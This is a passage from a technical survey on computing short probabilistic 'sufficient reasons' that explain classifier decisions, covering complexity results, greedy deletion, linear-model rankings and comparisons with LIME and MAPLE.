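This proof copies the row's values into the free features even when the row disagrees with the input on the fixed ones. It doesn't apply to the earlier method, which counts only matching rows, because an all-0s row never matches an all-1s input once any feature is fixed. Under the matching rule at δ = 1, a minimum set is the smallest group of features that separates the input from every row with a different decision. Finding it is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard to solve exactly, but a simple greedy method always comes within a factor of about ln(n) of the smallest possible size, where n is the number of rows. For 10,000 rows, that factor is about 9.

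Bassan and colleagues also state that no bounded approximation of the minimum exists, even with one data row. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the full set of *n* features always qualifies and is at most *n* times as large as the minimum. But adding a long block of features to their classifier, as Wäldchen and colleagues do, rules out every approximation factor of the form *n*^(1−α).

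### Averaging over all inputs

The search becomes much easier with the averaged precision described earlier, because fixing another feature never lowers it. The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no classifier. Suppose a share *g* of the inputs with certain fixed values receive a 1. An input from this group that receives a 1 has precision *g*, and one that receives a 0 has precision 1 − *g*, so the group's average precision is

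*g*² + (1 − *g*)².

Fixing one more feature splits the group. If *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the shares of the group in which that feature is 1 and 0, and *g*₁ and *g*₀ are the shares of 1 decisions in the two parts, the average rises by

2*P*₁*P*₀(*g*₁ − *g*₀)²,

which is never negative. For instance, splitting a group with *g* = 0.5 into equal halves with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.82.

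Greedy deletion therefore works. It starts with all features, repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the average least, and stops when any further removal would take the average below δ. For 20 features, this takes at most 210 evaluations. Bassan and colleagues proved that it finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any fast classifier when the distribution is a dataset. A related greedy method approximates the minimum size for neural networks and tree ensembles to within a factor that is constant for a fixed dataset. However, that guarantee requires independent features, which real datasets rarely have.

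The resulting set can be longer than necessary to explain one decision. Under the bank's rule, with all inputs equally likely, {guarantor} has an average precision of 0.81 and the best pair of features reaches 0.875. At δ = 0.95, meeting the averaged requirement therefore takes all three features, although a guarantor alone is a strict reason for any applicant who has one. The set can also be too weak to explain an individual decision, because precision can average 0.95 when it is 1 for 90% of applicants and only 0.5 for the rest.

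The table lists the results by model class. Completions are equally likely unless stated otherwise, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Classifier and setting | Minimum set | Subset-minimal set |
|---|---|---|
| Logical circuits | NP^PP-complete for δ from 1/2 to just below 1; hard to approximate, even with a gap | Hard when δ is part of the input, since circuits can represent trees |
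| Decision trees | Hard for every fixed δ; hard to approximate under a slightly stronger assumption | Polynomial at δ = 1; hard when δ is part of the input |
| Trees with bounded split number | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Monotone trees | Hard at δ = 1 | Polynomial |
| Networks and tree ensembles, free values copied from data rows | Hard, even with one row | Hard, even with one row |
| Any fast classifier, precision averaged over a dataset | Approximation for networks and tree ensembles if features are independent | Polynomial |

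## Shrinking a set one feature at a time

For most classifiers, no fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest δ-sufficient reason. An easier goal is a locally minimal set, whose precision drops below the threshold if any single feature is removed. The usual way to look for one is to use the deletion procedure for strict reasons, but with a precision check instead of the solver's proof.

### The procedure

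Izza, Huang and colleagues apply it to decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision diagrams, and Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva to random forests and small neural networks. The steps are the same in both cases:

1. Start from a set that is certain to pass, either all the features or a strict reason.
2. Put its features in some order.
3. Compute or estimate the precision of the set without the first feature.
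4. If that precision is at least δ, drop the feature for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Do the same for each of the other features in turn.

Izza, Huang and colleagues work through an example with a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a listener is young from whether they like each of five radio stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 5 and dislikes the other three, and the classifier predicts "young". The algorithm starts from the answers for stations 1, 2 and 5, which are a strict reason, and uses a precision threshold of δ = 0.85. Removing station 1 lowers the precision to 6/8, which is below the threshold, so station 1 stays. Removing station 2 instead gives 7/8, because the prediction then changes only for a listener who likes all five stations, so station 2 goes. Removing station 5 as well would lower the precision to 9/16, so station 5 stays and the result is {1, 5}.

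Starting from a strict reason, when one is easy to find, saves many checks. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the precision estimates must all be within 0.01, with a total error chance of 0.05. Starting from all the pixels takes 784 checks of 51,766 completions each, or about 41 million runs of the classifier. Starting from a strict reason of 29 pixels takes about one million. But deletion can only find subsets of the set it starts from, so in the first loan example, a run that starts from {income, record} can never reach {guarantor}.

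When the precisions are estimates, the final set's true precision can be below δ by the estimation error, and the procedure may keep a feature even though the true precision without it was slightly above δ.

### One pass may not be enough

Both papers describe the result of a single pass as locally minimal. This is true of strict reasons, but it can be false when δ is below 1, because removing a feature can raise the precision.

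Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a steady income and either a guarantor or no existing loan. An applicant with a steady income, a guarantor and an existing loan is approved. All completions are equally likely, the required precision δ is 0.7, and the features are tested in the order guarantor, existing loan, income. Removing the guarantor from the set lowers the precision to 1/2, so the guarantor stays. Removing the existing loan leaves the precision at 1, so the loan goes. Removing income would then leave only the guarantor, with a precision of 1/2, so income stays. The pass ends with {guarantor, income}, but income alone has a precision of 3/4 and would have been enough. The guarantor seemed necessary only because the existing loan, which counts against approval, was still in the set when the guarantor was tested.

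Repeating the pass until it removes nothing solves the problem but requires extra checks. Starting from the strict reason {guarantor, income} would also have avoided the problem here, but starting from a strict reason does not always work.

Bassan and colleagues proved that greedy deletion, which always removes the feature whose loss reduces precision the least, doesn't always reach a subset-minimal set for a single decision either. In the three-bit classifier at δ = 5/8, for example, it can't remove any bit, although the empty set passes.

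### Choosing the order

The result depends on the order in which features are tried for deletion, as it does for strict reasons. In the earlier example from Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, with a threshold of 0.7, {3} and {1, 2} are both subset-minimal, and the order determines which one deletion finds.

| Features fixed | Precision | Passes at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | yes |
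| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.5625 | no |
| 3 | 0.7 | yes |
| none | 0.55 | no |

If feature 3 is first in the order, it is removed, because {1, 2} has a precision of 0.75. The pass ends there, since neither feature 1 nor feature 2 is precise enough on its own. If feature 1 is first, the set shrinks to {2, 3} and then to {3}, which is just precise enough. Further passes would not shrink either {1, 2} or {3}. Four of the six possible orders end with {3}, and the two that begin with feature 3 end with {1, 2}.

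The natural strategy is to try removing the least important features first. For decision trees, Izza, Huang and colleagues compute how much precision the starting set would lose without each feature, and sort the features from the smallest loss to the largest. In the example, removing feature 2 lowers precision by 0.2 and removing any other feature lowers it by 0.25, so feature 2 is tried first and the pass ends with {3}. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva estimate importance by sampling, which works for any classifier.

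Some ways of ordering the features don't require calculating precision. For naive Bayes, Izza, Huang and colleagues sort features by how far the classifier's score could fall if the feature took its worst value. In preliminary tests, using the features' listed order gave longer explanations. Refaeli and colleagues use a similar idea in one of their baselines for strict reasons, which removes features from the least to the most locally sensitive.

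None of these scores guarantees the best order. In the first loan example, freeing any one of the three features does not lower precision, so they tie, and the guarantor may be freed first. At δ = 0.95 the pass then ends with the longer reason, {income, record}.

### How close deletion comes on decision trees

Decision trees are a good test of deletion because exact precision is easy to compute and a solver can find the true minimum. Izza, Huang and colleagues explained up to 500 inputs from each of seven datasets. They found minimum sets with z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. Their formula has a variable for each feature that marks it as fixed or free, and the number of completions that reach each leaf depends on these variables. The solver frees as many features as it can while keeping the precision at δ or above.

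The same formula can test whether a set found by deletion is subset-minimal. The solver must keep every feature outside the set free and also free at least one feature in it. If it can't do this without going below the threshold, no proper subset passes, so the set is subset-minimal.

The table gives average numbers of features. The last three columns are for δ = 0.9.

| Dataset (features) | Minimum strict reason | Minimum | Deletion | Deletion results that were subset-minimal |
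|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 96.4% |
| dermatology (34) | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| kr-vs-kp (36) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 99.0% |
| letter (16) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 100% |
| soybean (35) | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 98.5% |
| spambase (57) | 7.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| texture (40) | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 100% |

At δ = 0.95, between 99% and 100% of the results were subset-minimal. Every subset-minimal set is locally minimal, so at most 3.6% of the single-pass results on any of these datasets can have failed to be locally minimal. Deletion took 0.01 seconds or less on average, while finding a minimum set took between 0.35 and 18 seconds, so there is little reason to compute a minimum set for trees like these.

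The effect of relaxing the requirement varies much more. On spambase, tolerating a 10% failure rate cuts the minimum from 7.4 features to 2.4. On letter, it reduces the minimum by only half a feature, which seems a small gain for giving up the logical guarantee.

Results for decision diagrams were similar, and at least 94.6% of the sets produced by deletion were subset-minimal. For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza, Huang and colleagues applied deletion only to strict reasons longer than a target length. With a target of seven features and δ = 0.95, 92% of the explanations for agaricus, a mushroom dataset, met the target. On a chess dataset, only 64% did, even with δ lowered to 0.9.

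Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva later ran deletion on the same kind of trees, but estimated precision by sampling instead of computing it exactly. At δ = 0.9, the average lengths stayed within 0.2 features of the minimum. On texture, the average was 5.3, slightly below the minimum of 5.4. An exact method can't go below the minimum on the same inputs, so a few sets just under the threshold were probably accepted because of sampling error.

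### Random forests and small networks

The reductions are larger on random forests. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva started from a subset-minimal strict reason. They checked precision by sampling for the forests and by approximate model counting for the binarized digit networks. The table shows six of their 17 forest datasets and three of their seven digit pairs.

| Classifier and dataset | δ | Strict reason | After deletion | Average precision | Average time |
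|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, ionosphere | 0.95 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 6.6 seconds |
| Forest, german | 0.95 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 5.4 seconds |
| Forest, agaricus | 0.95 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 3.8 seconds |
| Forest, soybean | 0.95 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 | 4.1 seconds |
| Forest, recidivism | 0.95 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 1.8 seconds |
| Forest, parity5+5 | 0.95 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.4 seconds |
| Network, 0 versus 8 | 0.99 | 28.8 | 10.1 | not reported | 345 seconds |
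| Network, 1 versus 6 | 0.99 | 25.6 | 9.0 | not reported | 126 seconds |
| Network, 2 versus 6 | 0.99 | 18.6 | 12.0 | not reported | 28 seconds |

Ionosphere and german are the most favourable cases. On the median forest dataset, deletion kept 57% of the strict reason's features. Parity5+5 is close to the worst case by design, because its label depends on whether five of its ten features contain an odd or even number of 1s. For a classifier that has learned this rule exactly, freeing any one of the five changes the decision in half of the completions, so no threshold above one half can shorten the explanation.

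The choice of strict reason may exaggerate how much tolerating failures shortens a reason. A subset-minimal strict reason can be much longer than a minimum one, as it was for the HELOC credit data. If the same is true of ionosphere, part of the drop from 21.5 to 2.9 comes from starting with a long set. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva don't give minimum lengths for the forests, either strict or relaxed, so the two effects can't be separated.

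They also tried starting from a larger set, containing every feature in at least one subset-minimal strict reason. They ordered these features by the share of those reasons in which each one appears. On 15 of the 17 forest datasets, the final lengths were within 0.6 features of those reached by starting from a single strict reason. The exceptions were adult (5.0 features instead of 3.2) and twonorm (8.1 instead of 4.4). Collecting the strict reasons can be slow, and took an average of 230 seconds per input on soybean.

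For the digit networks, relaxing the requirement made explanations shorter but much slower to compute. A strict reason took about half a second. All 11 runs that timed out were on the 0-versus-8 task. Most of the extra time goes to the model counter, which calls a solver many times for each feature.

### How much could the empty set explain?

A short explanation is less impressive if the classifier makes the same decision for nearly every random input. On the decision trees, the shortest minimum set at δ = 0.9 had one feature, so the empty set's precision, which is the share of random inputs that get the same decision, was below 0.9 for every decision explained. It may still have been high enough to make one or two features sufficient.

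For the forests and networks, the published averages don't show whether deletion returned the empty set for some inputs, because Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva report neither the precision of the empty set nor separate lengths for each class. Suppose a forest returns one class for just over 95% of random inputs, and two thirds of the explained inputs belong to that class. Deletion could then return the empty set for all the explained inputs in that class. The overall average could still be 2.9 features, as on ionosphere, if the remaining third averaged 8.7 features.

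If two thirds of the ionosphere explanations were empty, their precision could be at most about 0.97, because a higher value would push the overall average above the reported 0.96. So the empty set could account for most of the short explanations only if its precision fell in a narrow range just above the threshold. But the averages can't rule out a precision of 0.90, which would also make short explanations easy to find.

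The same doubt applies to the digit networks. Uniformly random completions are mostly static, which a network may nearly always assign to the same digit. Explanations for that digit would then need few pixels and those for the other many, so the average number of pixels would not be typical of either digit.

Measuring this would take little computation, because with uniform completions the precision of the empty set is the same for every input that receives the same decision. One sample of 18,445 random inputs is therefore enough to estimate it for each class to within 0.01. Anyone who publishes lengths for relaxed reasons could add these estimates in one extra column.

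### Larger networks

Recent work on deletion in larger networks has focused on strict reasons. The abstraction method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, by Bassan and colleagues, reduces the computation each solver query needs. Boumazouza and colleagues remove the need to choose a deletion order. After each round of discarding pixels, they shrink the region of allowed changes to the image and repeat. They use adversarial attacks, which search for changes that flip the decision, to judge how far the result is from a minimal one.

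Relaxed deletion could start from a strict reason found by one of these tools, but only after checking that the reason's precision is at least δ. Most of these reasons allow each free pixel to change only slightly. If precision is measured by filling in the free pixels at random over their whole range, it may be well below δ for the same set.

Sampling makes each check feasible on a large network, but it does not solve the problem of minimality. Bassan and colleagues list as an open question how to preserve a guarantee of minimality when the precisions are only estimates, and how much error would be compatible with such a guarantee.

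## Algorithms that give a guarantee in polynomial time

No fast algorithm, including deletion, can guarantee a set close to the minimum size for every classifier and every input. A guarantee is still possible if the requirements are weaker, for instance if the algorithm only has to handle simple classifiers or is allowed to fail on some inputs.

### Linear models with a movable threshold

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of yes-or-no features with a cut-off. Subercaseaux and colleagues found that, for these classifiers, one can rank the features once by how much changing each would push the sum towards the other decision, and then fix them in that order.

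The earlier five-feature example had weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a cut-off of 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6, so it is classified as 1. Changing feature 3 from 0 to 1 would lower the total by 3, so its score is 3. Changing feature 2 from 0 to 1 would raise the total by 1, so its score is −1. The five scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features fixed | Score of the last one | Completions | Receive 1 | Precision |
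|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 32 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum set therefore has two features at δ = 0.85 and three at δ = 0.95.

To see why the ranking works, suppose feature 1 is fixed and we can fix one more, either feature 3 or feature 4. The one left free keeps its original value in half of the completions, and then the total is the same under both choices. In the other half it flips, which lowers the total by 3 if feature 3 is free and by 2 if feature 4 is free, so fixing feature 3 is better. The same comparison works for any two features, so the *k* features with the highest scores have the highest precision of any set of *k* features. Decision trees have no such ranking, which is why finding a minimum set is hard for them.

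Precision also never falls as features are fixed in this order. Fixing a feature with a positive score prevents a harmful flip, and once only features with negative scores are free, no completion can fail. A binary search can therefore find how many features to fix, with nine precision checks for 500 features.

Exact precision is hard to compute even for linear classifiers, and sampling can give the wrong answer when the precision is very close to the threshold. To avoid this, Subercaseaux and colleagues have the user state δ and a small tolerance η, and their algorithm draws the actual threshold at random between δ − η and δ + η. The drawn threshold is unlikely to be very close to any of the precisions the search checks. With probability 1 − β, the result is a minimum set for the drawn threshold. In the example with δ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the drawn threshold is at most 0.875 a quarter of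 the time, and the algorithm then returns {1, 3}. Otherwise it returns {1, 3, 4}.

The running time is proportional to *d* / (η²β²) for *d* features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 500 features, η = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the algorithm draws at least 300 million completions per check, which Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge is already a lot of computation. Most of it ensures that the set is exactly minimum for a single threshold. With about 37,500 completions per check, all nine estimates in a binary search at a fixed δ are within 0.01 of the truth with probability 0.99. The search then returns a set with precision of at least δ − 0.01, and no smaller set reaches δ + 0.01. This seems good enough for most purposes.

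A small change in the threshold can still change the length a lot. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when a key feature and at least 4,918 of 10,000 others are 1, and every feature of the input is 1. The key feature alone has a precision of just over 0.95, but reaching 0.96 takes about ten more features. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two lengths can grow almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. A user who cares most about length can centre the interval slightly below δ, so that the result is never longer than the smallest set that meets δ.

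The ranking depends on every free feature being equally likely to flip. This is true of uniform completions and of the σ family of distributions centred on the input, but not of features drawn at their observed frequencies. Suppose a classifier has weights 3 and 2 and a cut-off of 5, so both features must be 1. If the first feature is 1 for 99% of people and the second for 50%, fixing the first gives a precision of 0.5 and fixing the second gives 0.99, although the first has the higher score. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave this case open for minimum sets.

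For linear models with independent features, every locally minimal set is subset-minimal. One pass of deletion is enough to find such a set if it frees the features with negative scores first, because the remaining features can only raise the precision. This order would have prevented the earlier mistake, in which deletion kept an unnecessary guarantor because an existing loan was still in the set.

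### A guarantee for most inputs

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for any classifier with yes-or-no features and only needs to be able to run it. The guarantee limits a reason's length in terms of the classifier's *certificate complexity*, *C*, which is the size of the smallest strict reason for an input, averaged over all inputs. The earlier classifier returns 1 when at least three of its ten features are 1. Its smallest strict reasons have three features for each of the 968 inputs that receive a 1 and eight for each of the 56 that receive a 0, so *C* is (968 × 3 + 56 × 8) / 1,024, or about 3.3.

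Here *q* is the tolerated failure rate, 1 − δ, and *r* is the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. For an input drawn uniformly at random, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − *r* of returning a set of features with a failure rate of at most *q*. The size of the set is at most polynomial in *C*, 1/*q* and 1/*r*, and does not depend on the total number of features, *d*. The running time and the number of classifier runs are polynomial in *C*, 1/*q*, 1/*r* and *d*.

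The method builds on an older idea of training a decision tree to imitate the classifier and using the features on the input's path as the explanation. A tree that imitates a complicated classifier well may be too large to build. A tree of depth 50 can have 2⁵⁰ leaves, but each input passes through only 50 of its nodes. Blanc and colleagues therefore compute only the nodes on the path of the input they want to explain, which they call learning the tree *implicitly*.

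At each node, the algorithm picks the feature that most reduces the classifier's *noise sensitivity*, the probability that the decision changes when each feature of a random input has a small chance of being redrawn. Suppose the decision depends only on whether two of many features are equal, and each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn. Each then flips with probability 0.05, so the decision changes with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged. But precision is one half whichever single feature is fixed, so a search that always adds the feature with the largest gain in precision, as Anchors does, may add all the irrelevant features first.

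The path ends at a fixed depth. The algorithm then estimates the set's failure rate by sampling, and returns nothing if the rate is above *q*.

The guarantee covers most inputs, not all, because the tree is only accurate on average. Suppose *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1. The algorithm requires a tree that differs from the classifier on at most *qr*/2 = 0.25% of all inputs. If more than 10% of inputs fell into leaves where the two differed on more than 2.5% of inputs, they would differ on more than 0.25% of all inputs. So at least 90% of inputs are in leaves where the classifier agrees with the tree on at least 97.5% of inputs. The path to such a leaf is a precise explanation for any input in the leaf that the classifier and the tree decide the same way.

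But some inputs in such a leaf receive the other decision, and for them the same path has a precision of at most 2.5%. One example is a declined applicant whose path is typical of approved applicants. Such an applicant may be especially likely to ask for an explanation. Because of the final check, the algorithm rarely gives this applicant a bad explanation, but it may give none.

The length guarantee is also an average, so an input with a one-feature strict reason can get a much longer set if most other inputs need many features. The averaging is why the result doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern the smallest set for one particular input.

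The assumption of uniformly random inputs is a more serious limitation. Almost all uniformly random images look like noise, so an algorithm could meet the guarantee without explaining any photographs. Blanc and colleagues list this assumption and the restriction to yes-or-no features as the main limitations of their work. They attribute both to the tree-learning method, since the rest of the argument works more generally.

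The polynomial is also enormous. The proof uses a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which implies that some tree of depth proportional to *C*²/*a*⁹ differs from the classifier on at most a fraction *a* of inputs. For *C* = 3.3 and *a* = 0.0025, this is more than 10²⁰ even without constant factors, and the bound on the depth of the tree the algorithm follows is roughly the cube of that. The resulting bound on explanation length does not grow with the number of features, but it is too large to be useful for a classifier of ordinary size.

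### Choosing the best few features

Bounia and Koriche choose a fixed number *k* of features from a strict reason that the user has already found. This narrows the search but can miss a better set that includes features outside that reason. They proved that even this restricted choice is NP-hard for decision trees.

A greedy algorithm starts with the strict reason and repeatedly frees the feature that adds the fewest failing completions. Since the failure rate can rise as features are added, the algorithm records the set at every size from *k* down to zero and returns the one with the lowest failure rate. This takes polynomial time for decision trees, because their failing completions are easy to count.

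The number of failing completions is *supermodular*, which means that freeing a feature adds at least as many failures when other features are already free. In the ten-feature classifier with all features at 1, freeing the three features of a strict reason one at a time adds 1, 9 and 46 failures. Bounia and Koriche's guarantee depends on how uneven these increases are, which they measure by the *curvature* *c*. For each feature, they divide the increase from freeing it first by the increase from freeing it last, and *c* is one minus the smallest of these ratios. In this example, *c* = 1 − 1/46.

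The failure rate of the returned set is at most (e^*p* − 1)/*p* times the best possible, where *p* = *c*/(1 − *c*). Here *p* is 45 and the factor is nearly 10¹⁸, so the guarantee is useless, although the algorithm finds the best set. A second algorithm adds features instead of removing them and has a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), or 46, but may use more than *k* features. For *k* = 2 the best failure rate is 1/256, so the second algorithm guarantees a failure rate of at most 18%. The guarantees are strong only when the increases are nearly equal. In the three-bit classifier, every freed bit adds exactly one failure, so *c* = 0 and greedy removal is optimal.

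In Bounia and Koriche's experiments on decision trees, the greedy algorithms found accurate explanations and could handle inputs with more features than Arenas and colleagues' solver-based method could.

In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) treat the classifier as a black box and use a constraint solver to look for a small set of features with the lowest error. The problem is intractable even for classifiers with two classes, so this approach gives up polynomial running time.

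### Replacing the set with a linear function

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche and colleagues keep the budget but give each chosen feature a weight. They code every feature as −1 or +1. An explanation is a list of weights, at most *k* of them nonzero, for which the weighted sum of the original input's features exactly equals the model's output. They call this equality *anchoring*, which is unrelated to the Anchors algorithm.

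Weights can also explain models that output a number. In one of their examples, a customer is offered a loan at 8% interest. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. A set containing these two features would not show the customer that one lowered the rate and the other raised it.

The *relevance error* of such an explanation is the failure rate among inputs with the same weighted sum as the original. Unless some weights cancel exactly, these inputs are just the completions of the features with nonzero weights, so the relevance error is the failure rate of an ordinary feature set. Minimising it is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, as it is for sets. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the *fidelity error*, which is the average over all inputs *z* of

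(weighted sum at *z* − *f(z)*)² / 4.

For a classifier with outputs −1 and +1, this quantity is 0 when the weighted sum equals the decision and 1 when it equals the opposite decision. It is easy to estimate because every sampled input can be used, not only those that match the original.

Under the σ family of distributions, the two errors are related by

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* × fidelity error.

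The proof uses the inputs whose weighted sum matches that of the original input. Anchoring makes this sum equal to the original decision, so a matching input contributes 1 to the fidelity error if its decision differs from the original and 0 otherwise. The other inputs contribute zero or more, so the fidelity error is at least the relevance error times the probability of a matching input. An input is sure to match if all the features with nonzero weights keep their values. There are at most *k* such features, and each keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)).

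| σ | Chance that a free feature changes | Factor for *k* = 5 | Fidelity error that guarantees a precision of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.79 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.89 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.28 | 0.039 |

The bound works in only one direction, so a small relevance error does not guarantee a small fidelity error. In the first loan example, a weight of 1 on the guarantor and 0 on everything else satisfies anchoring for an approved applicant with a guarantor. The relevance error is zero because the guarantor is a strict reason. But half of all inputs have no guarantor, and the bank still approves a quarter of these, the ones with a steady income and a clean record. At σ = 0 the fidelity error is therefore 1/8 and the bound is 1/4. A search guided by fidelity can therefore overlook a very good explanation because that explanation describes the classifier poorly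 on other inputs.

Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error on a sample in two ways. An integer-programming solver finds the exact optimum but can take exponential time. *Iterative hard thresholding* runs in polynomial time. At each step, it adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest weights that satisfy the budget and anchoring. Its fidelity error is guaranteed to be at most 1 + 81*k* cosh²(σ/2) times the optimum on the sample, plus a small sampling error. For *k* = 5 and σ = 1, that factor is about 516, and converting to relevance error multiplies it by 4.79.

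### Comparison with LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues tested both methods on neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. They explained ten inputs per dataset with *k* = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. They also ran two other tools for comparison: LIME, a popular tool that fits a linear function to the model's outputs near an input, and MAPLE, which does something similar but uses a random forest to decide which samples count as near.

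Neither LIME nor MAPLE is designed to satisfy both the anchoring constraint and the limit on length. LIME kept to five features but violated anchoring in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, its weighted sum at the original input gave the opposite class. MAPLE violated anchoring in 84% of cases and has no limit on length. On the dataset with 1,652 features, it used an average of 598.

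The table gives average errors on fresh samples for five of the eight classification datasets. "Exact" is the integer-programming solver, stopped after 120 seconds, and "fast" is iterative hard thresholding.

| Dataset (features) | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, fast | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval (17) | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
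| COMPAS (20) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 |
| Adult (42) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Nomao (149) | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| Musk (644) | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.133 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error, because ignoring anchoring lets it search among more functions. But its relevance error was higher than the exact method's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both of their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

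The fast method came within 6% of the exact method's fidelity error on every dataset and took at most 0.15 seconds on average. On datasets with 149 or more features, the solver proved its result optimal within the time limit in only 2 of 60 cases. So the fast method is the better choice for large inputs, even though its theoretical factor is poor.

The bound guaranteed little about these explanations. The lowest average fidelity error on a classification dataset was 0.106, and after multiplying by the factor of 4.79, this guarantees a precision of only 49%. On Nomao the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. Measured precision was much higher, but its average exceeded 95% only on Credit Approval, and it averaged about 77% on Nomao with five features. A user who needs a guarantee for one explanation would do better to estimate the precision of the chosen features by sampling completions.

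Koriche and colleagues left Anchors out of the comparison because it returns a set of features, not a linear function. But for classifiers, relevance error also applies to a set, so including Anchors would have let readers judge whether fitting a linear function is a good way to choose the features.

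## Finding relevant features in large image and text networks

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 input values. Testing once whether each value can be deleted, with every precision estimated to within 0.01 and a total error chance of 0.05, would take almost 12 billion runs of the network. At this scale, researchers have mostly stopped testing features one at a time. Some adjust all the features together, some train the network to pick out a sufficient set itself, and others take a set from an existing explanation tool and measure how reliable it is.

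### Weights instead of a yes-or-no choice

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, give each feature a weight between 0 and 1. A feature with weight 1 keeps its original value, a feature with weight 0 takes a random value, and anything in between produces a mixture. If *x* is the original input, *n* a random input and *s* the list of weights, the mixed input *y* has the features

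*yᵢ* = *sᵢxᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*)*nᵢ*.

The method's name, rate-distortion explanation, comes from the theory of lossy data compression. The *rate* is the total weight, which measures how much of the input the explanation keeps. The *distortion* measures how far the network's score for the chosen class moves when the rest is random. Writing Φ for that score, the distortion is

*D(s)* = E[ ½(Φ(*x*) − Φ(*y*))² ],

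where E stands for the average over random inputs *n*. The method looks for the weights that minimise

*D(s)* + λ(*s*₁ + … + *s_d*).

A larger λ makes weight more expensive and so leaves fewer features in the explanation.

Weights can change gradually, so a program can use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. But a weight between 0 and 1 mixes a feature's original value with a random one, while a completion uses one or the other. Suppose a score adds up 100 independent pixels, each with random variance *v*. Keeping 50 pixels and freeing the others leaves a variance of 50*v*. Giving all 100 pixels a weight of 0.5 uses the same total weight but leaves only 25*v*, because halving a random value divides its variance by four. The objective can therefore be lower for partial weights on many pixels than for full weights on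 a few. To get a set of features, the user has to apply a cut-off to the weights, and the resulting set may behave differently from the mixture.

### Passing averages through the layers

Gradient descent needs the distortion at every step, and estimating it by sampling could take too many runs. Macdonald and colleagues use the fact that the distortion depends only on the mean and variance of the score:

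*D(s)* = ½(Φ(*x*) − mean of Φ(*y*))² + ½ · variance of Φ(*y*).

They approximate both with assumed density filtering, which treats the values in each layer as normally distributed.

1. Give every feature a weight of 0.2.
2. Compute the mean and variance of each mixed feature. A white pixel (brightness 1) with weight 0.5, whose random value has mean 0.2 and variance 0.09, gets a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.0225.
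3. Pass these through the weighted sums of the next layer. The means add up with the network's weights, and the variances with the squares of those weights.
4. Pass the results through the neurons, which replace negative values with zero. A sum with mean 1 and variance 1 comes out with mean 1.08 and variance 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the output, compute the objective, adjust the feature weights by gradient descent and return to step 2.

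Step 3 assumes that the values within a layer are uncorrelated, which can be badly wrong. If two neurons carry the same random value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true variance of the result is zero, but the rule adds the two variances. A second version of the method therefore also tracks the main correlations in a compressed table.

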